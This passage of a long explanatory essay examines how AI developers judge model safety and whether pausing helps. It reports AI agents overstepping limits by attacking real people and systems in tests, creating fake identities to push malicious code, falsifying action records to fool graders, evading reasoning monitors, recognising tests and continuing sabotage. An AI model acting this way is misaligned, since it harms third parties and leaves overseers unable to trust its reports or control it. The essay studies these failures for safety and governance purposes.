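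So even a judgement made afterwards, with the facts available and outside experts on site, depended on an AI whose reliability was in doubt. Assessing the next model is harder, because the developer must predict its behaviour. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in a government test

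AISI's incident involved a hacking exercise on a simulated network, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* identified a total of 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and were directed against real people or organisations.

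| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Elsewhere, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

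AISI had weighed and accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when general security software flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within about an hour.

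AISI, which exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems, did not expect behaviour this severe. Mistakes in some runs partly explain it, because they made the exercise look impossible without going beyond its limits, much as in ExploitGym. But the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### The gap between what the model said and what it did

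In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described its targets as part of the simulation. If it really believed this, the incident might be better evidence of how well it understood the situation than of its willingness to hurt people. AISI tested this explanation by replaying the exercise in a fully simulated setting, where nobody could be harmed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In a summary of the work, AISI (2026) reported that telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

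This weakens one of the easiest kinds of safety evidence to collect. A developer can ask a model thousands of questions about what would be harmful, and a good score shows that the model can recognise harm. But the developer needs to know what the model will do many hours into a difficult task, when the harmful route looks like the only one left. On this evidence, a model that answers the questions well can still take that route.

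It also creates a problem for anyone who judges a model's conduct by reading its reasoning. A monitor that finds the words "these people are simulated" may let the action pass, and a researcher may exclude the case because the model did not think the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. That seems right when the model has poor reasons for thinking it is in a simulation, since it could reach the same conclusion for equally poor reasons in a real company's network.

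Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which may mean that Anthropic's training had improved. They also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or the models' suspicion of a test explains the better behaviour, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

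Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, makes this disagreement hard to settle. Suppose a model recognises 40 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of the rest. Its developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 3 per cent. If its successor recognises 80 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 10 per cent of the rest, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, although the new model misbehaves twice as often when it thinks it isn't being tested.

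In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests. But its system card also recorded more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This makes the similar scores weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly outside tests.

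Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to attack, and OpenAI's agents focused on the grader because they had identified their task as a test. Developers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the score. They have to find out, for each kind of test, whether this awareness makes a model look safer or less safe than it is.

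Researchers can try to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work sessions that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, which is directly relevant to the plan to use them for that research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had already begun about twice as often as Opus 4.6. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested, and it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

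### Models that learn to please the grader

A model may also do well on a safety test because training has taught it to work out what a grader will reward. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic grader rewards its successes. When the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, the model can get more reward by meeting the criteria.

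In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. In a hypothetical case, a model taught that graders prefer long answers and users prefer short ones would be serving the grader if it wrote long answers. Versions from later in training did what the grader wanted more often.

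The run left out safety training and o3 is an old model, so the experiment does not show how strongly current products have this tendency. But OpenAI's agents in July behaved as one would expect from the result. They worked for days to satisfy a check that they only imagined the grader made. METR found that they tried to falsify the record of their actions and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. Whenever they explained why, they said they meant to fool the automatic grader, not a human reader.

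That last detail is mildly comforting because it suggests that the agents were not plotting against their developers. But it gives little reason to trust safety tests, since most of them also have a grader. In a typical honesty test, it is obvious which answers the grader will reward. A model that has learned to please graders would behave honestly in the test, but might not when it works for a user who can't check its answers.

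### How far models differ

Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for AI agents in 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

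These large differences suggest that making models capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat, since the two worst models are not the most advanced. Knowing which company made a model also tells you little about how much it cheats, since two of Google's models are nearly 55 percentage points apart. A developer that wanted help with alignment research would have good reason to choose from the models that cheat least.

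Yet the system card for the model with the lowest rate also reported more signs of recognising tests. This may explain some of the model's advantage, but the published figures cannot show how much. Even if the true rate were 0.8 per cent and each task carried that risk independently, an agent doing 100 research tasks would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating on at least one.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

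Companies also formally judge how dangerous a model is, using safety policies that set thresholds, or levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out. The company based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic had surveyed 18 people about Claude Opus 4.5, with the same result.

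The respondents used the models heavily, and their answer was probably right. Anthropic later estimated that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's research and development work that February. But Opus 4.6 also powered the agents that outscored two researchers on weak-to-strong supervision in April. Whether that counts as doing an entry-level researcher's work depends on how much of the job is choosing problems and noticing when a result is wrong. The threshold didn't specify this, so respondents had to judge it for themselves.

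The small number of respondents is a modest weakness. If a tenth of the company's staff had disagreed, a random group of 16 would still have been unanimous about 19 per cent of the time. The larger problem, which even a survey of 1,600 would not fix, is that colleagues share the same tools, habits and commercial interest in the answer. The programmers in METR's first trial were also experienced, and they were wrong about whether AI was making them faster or slower. Greenblatt, who complained that Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect better conduct from its models, was partly objecting to the same reliance on staff experience.

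Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help someone make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could help make a novel kind. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the kind of testing used would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

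His doubt is hard to answer, because nobody can test a model against a list of weapons that do not yet exist. Testers have to use substitutes, such as difficult biology problems, and decide what score would be alarming. If ability jumps from one model to the next, they could misjudge the new model without warning, even after judging the earlier ones correctly.

### How much reassurance the outcomes give

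Neither incident caused a disaster. Hugging Face lost some private data and login details, and AISI found no real-world harm from its agents. Both organisations published detailed accounts that embarrassed them. OpenAI also paused some training and let outsiders examine its records during its own inquiry. The systems were running without the protections that customers' versions have. These facts support the view that developers can make mistakes with present systems, learn from them and carry on.

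These cases also bear on the chance that a misjudgement proves catastrophic, which is one of the inputs to the break-even example. Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, bringing the total to six known cases, none catastrophic. If these were a fair sample, they would be compatible with a chance of catastrophe anywhere from zero to about 39 per cent per mistake. All six involved systems that could not easily have caused a catastrophe, so they are even weaker evidence about more capable systems.

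The lack of protections in these cases is less reassuring for automated alignment research than for ordinary customers, because the research would take place inside companies, often with new models, broad access and unusual tasks. OpenAI's agents escaped in that kind of setting. AISI draws a similar lesson and adds that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The malicious code in its test failed because a volunteer was careful. A more capable agent might have written more convincing code or found a busier maintainer.

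### Why known failures give no error rate

A list of known incidents cannot show how often developers misjudge safety, because some incidents go unnoticed. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test had connected it by mistake. In August, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed some records, which contained a fourth case that had gone unnoticed since January.

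*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This is weaker evidence that little was left to find than an independent search would have provided, because Anthropic had also relied on AI agents for the first search, and the two searches could both miss a failure that Claude does not recognise as one.

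These figures don't give the rate at which developers misjudge safety. Four incidents in 481 million records is one in 120 million, three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one in five of AISI's runs. These rates are hard to compare because most of the 481 million records gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI's exercise gave it an excellent one. All three also measure misbehaviour by models, whereas an error rate for developers would require a count of every time someone judged a system safe, including the uneventful cases that nobody recorded.

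Undiscovered mistakes add to the uncertainty. If the six known cases are nine-tenths of all such mistakes and developers made 1,000 judgements of this kind, they were wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the six are only a tenth of the mistakes and developers made 200 judgements, they were wrong 30 per cent of the time. In the break-even example, a developer could tolerate up to a 14 per cent chance of misjudgement, so the six incidents are compatible with either going ahead or stopping.

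Developers could collect better evidence by recording, before each test or release, how likely they think particular kinds of misbehaviour are, and letting outsiders score these forecasts afterwards. They could also have people check a random sample of the records that AI monitors have passed, to estimate how much the monitors miss. AISI has begun reviewing past tests with a scan of around 40,000 older records, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

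A good record would still take a long time to build. In the break-even example, a developer passing through five generations of AI had to misjudge safety less than about 3 per cent of the time at each generation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was that low, it would need about 100 correct judgements in a row, all about systems similar to the next one. The leading companies release a handful of major models a year, and each differs from the last in the ways that matter most.

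## What developers have done with the time, and what delay is forecast to buy

A developer that distrusts its own safety assessment can slow down and use the time to improve it. The case for near-dangerous systems assumes that developers will do this once they reach the window. Developers had little track record on this until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI twice paused some of its training and Anthropic postponed a training run.

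Earlier that year, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported in February that the company had replaced the pledge with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic called on the leading developers to slow down together but did not offer to pause by itself.

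### Amodei's case for slowing down

By September, two things had convinced Amodei that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

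He still thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little misbehaviour to study. Researchers now have plenty to study, which is why he expects an extra year or two to help so much.

This is a reasonable argument about studying models, but a pause has other uses. In 2023, companies could have started improving their security against theft and legislators could have worked on the rules that Amodei now wants, since neither task required a model capable of deception.

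### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI was the first developer to pause, and it did so twice, each time after an incident. On 18 August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

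In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described the changes it had made. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and it reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release.

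Most of these changes strengthen containment. In the break-even example, better containment lowers the chance that a misjudgement proves catastrophic, so the pauses were useful. But the changes would not make a misaligned model better aligned. Eleven days is hardly long enough to find out why a model searched for a gap in its sandbox, though it may be long enough to close a known gap.

### Anthropic's delay and its critics

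On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

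In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in its models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has now moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to projects on alignment and related problems.

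Amodei also announced a waiting period, which he called an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He suggested the law require 60 to 90 days.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind these steps. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and that rivals follow Anthropic's example on safety to attract staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.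 He accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up a short-term advantage to do the right thing, but says it does not always do so.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has compared developing superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises this to 85 km/h because of the details announced in November.

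Others doubted that the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, estimates that postponing the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is a little longer.

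It is so short because Anthropic is not stopping its research. Its staff and agents can go on looking for better training methods with the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they find. What the company loses is the extra speed that the new model would have given its research during those six weeks. A formula much simpler than the group's model shows the effect. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, then

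days lost = days of delay × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster, a 42-day delay would lose 42 × (1 − 1/1.06), or about 2.4 days of progress. The loss would be seven days if the model made research 20 per cent faster, and 21 days if it doubled the speed. It would reach the full 42 days only if research stopped altogether during the delay.

The group's estimate covers only how the postponed run affects when dangerous capabilities arrive. It does not measure how much better protected or aligned the next model will be, and it leaves out the transfer of staff, which may matter more. If 100 people stay in their new jobs for a year, they will do 100 person-years of safety work, and capabilities teams will have to work without them.

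The 14-day wait should cause a longer delay because it applies to every new model. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. If each generation doubled the speed of research, each wait would cause a delay of seven days by the formula above, for a total of 42. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the 14-day rule through the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The doubling is a guess, so the two figures are close partly by luck, but both are small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

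A stricter measure would limit the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that it can spend on improving capabilities. The table compares the forecasts.

| Measure | What it delays | Forecast delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks, research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
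| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
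| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Only the cap is forecast to gain close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and Larsen and Dean think even that year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover. All these forecasts come from the AI Futures Project or from others using its model, so if the group is wrong about how quickly AI can improve itself, that error will tend to affect them all. The forecast in the first row is more robust than the others, because postponing a training run while research continues gains little time under almost any assumptions.

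### Whether AI labour goes to safety

Extra time helps alignment only if someone uses it for alignment research. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, has asked whether companies with human-level AI would use it to work on alignment or on capabilities. OpenAI set a discouraging precedent when it promised computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, then dissolved the team within a year.

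Companies now have far more AI labour to divide. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. At that ratio, a company of 1,000 people working 40-hour weeks would have 240,000 agent-hours a week. Anthropic's April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision used 800 agent-hours in total. Outsiders cannot tell whether published experiments like that one are nearly all the alignment work that agents do at Anthropic or a small sample of it.

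People also have to keep track of what agents do. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A company that gave its safety teams more agents but no more people might gain little. This is another reason to take the transfer of 100 staff seriously.

No leading company appears to publish a regular breakdown of its computing power between safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean illustrate one with an imaginary company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for all other research, including safety. Under the change they propose, capabilities research falls to 19 per cent, other research rises to 11 per cent and serving customers rises to just over half.

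A company could also give safety research more computing power by taking it from customers rather than from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these options in an economic model. If full-speed development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. The best policy Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

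This would help companies that cannot risk falling behind, since they could gain most of the safety without delaying. But the model depends on an assumption about how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. If safety work mainly needs calendar time, for instance to wait for long training runs or for people to think, extra chips will not replace that time.

The 14-day wait partly answers Dickens. During the wait, a new model can be used for alignment research but not capabilities research, so for two weeks safety researchers could have better help than capabilities researchers, which would be rare. The company would also be giving alignment work to the model whose behaviour it has had the least time to study.

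### Deciding in advance when to stop

A company that waits until a dangerous moment to decide whether to stop will be deciding when it has the most to lose by stopping. In 2025, Forethought proposed warning signs that should trigger a pause. Anthropic's old pledge had such a trigger, and the company gave it up when rivals did not slow down.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a trigger that several companies could use. It is based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. People often convert loss into perplexity:

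perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts the next piece of text with the same uncertainty, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely options. More capable models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, since it doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think further training alone may be enough to turn existing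 pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words that do occur. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler tricks.

A limit on training also lets unused discoveries accumulate, as Anthropic's six-week delay does. Researchers keep finding better methods that they are not yet allowed to use on a large model. If a company then breaks the limit, or everyone agrees to relax it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods, but they support Pachocki's proposal even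 without that change.

Deciding when to lift the limit may be harder than enforcing it. Two laboratories can measure perplexity on the same text and get comparable numbers, but it is hard to check whether people understand a model well enough to go further. A measurable milestone would be easier to check, but developers could train towards it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would judge.

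### Competition, antitrust law and China

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow AI development. The signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a cautious company might give in to that pressure. Its leaders might think there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if they build powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping would then let the rival win and worsen the odds. But every company can believe it is the careful one. The argument also depends on the rival's speed and care staying fixed, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's progress makes its rivals hurry.

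Slowing down together would remove this problem, but competition law restricts what rivals can agree about their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. A limit that each company adopts separately, as Pachocki's could be, may carry less legal risk.

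Amodei thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. He calls the six-week delay very substantial because it is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the AI Futures Project is right, though, Anthropic is giving up only two or three days of progress towards the most dangerous capabilities, so the delay reduces the lead only slightly but also adds little time before those capabilities arrive. The year or two that Amodei wants would use up the entire lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

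Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the country resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

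Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could delay for longer than its lead suggests, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips while American companies cannot, or export controls breaking down.

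The other reason is that China's progress partly depends on America's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and American ones stop for six months. The lead would shrink to two months if Chinese progress were entirely independent, but only to about five if half of it came from copying. How much Chinese developers rely on copying is disputed.

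### What embedded evaluators could verify

Rivals and governments have little reason to match a delay that they cannot confirm. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as those from METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators are meant to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic had started working with them by the end of November.

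Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. Since then, Amodei has called for a law requiring embedded evaluators and letting the government block a dangerous model. Until such a law exists, an evaluator can report that Anthropic has broken a promise but cannot force the company to keep it.

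Some promises are also easier to check than others. Evaluators with access to a company's computers could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had begun, but they would find it harder to confirm that nobody had used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, because safety and capabilities teams run many of the same experiments.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors need a record of how a company uses all its computing power, because without one the company could use unmonitored machines to break almost any other restriction. In a fuller version of the proposal to cap capabilities research, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 per cent of all its computing power,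 auditors would notice the cut from 64 to 19 per cent in the earlier example. But they could not be sure of the size of a small safety programme, because the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that the example company uses for all its other research.

Evaluators could confirm in January that Anthropic waited six weeks and that the people it transferred worked on alignment. The decision to start the run will still depend on whether the company thinks its alignment and security have improved enough.
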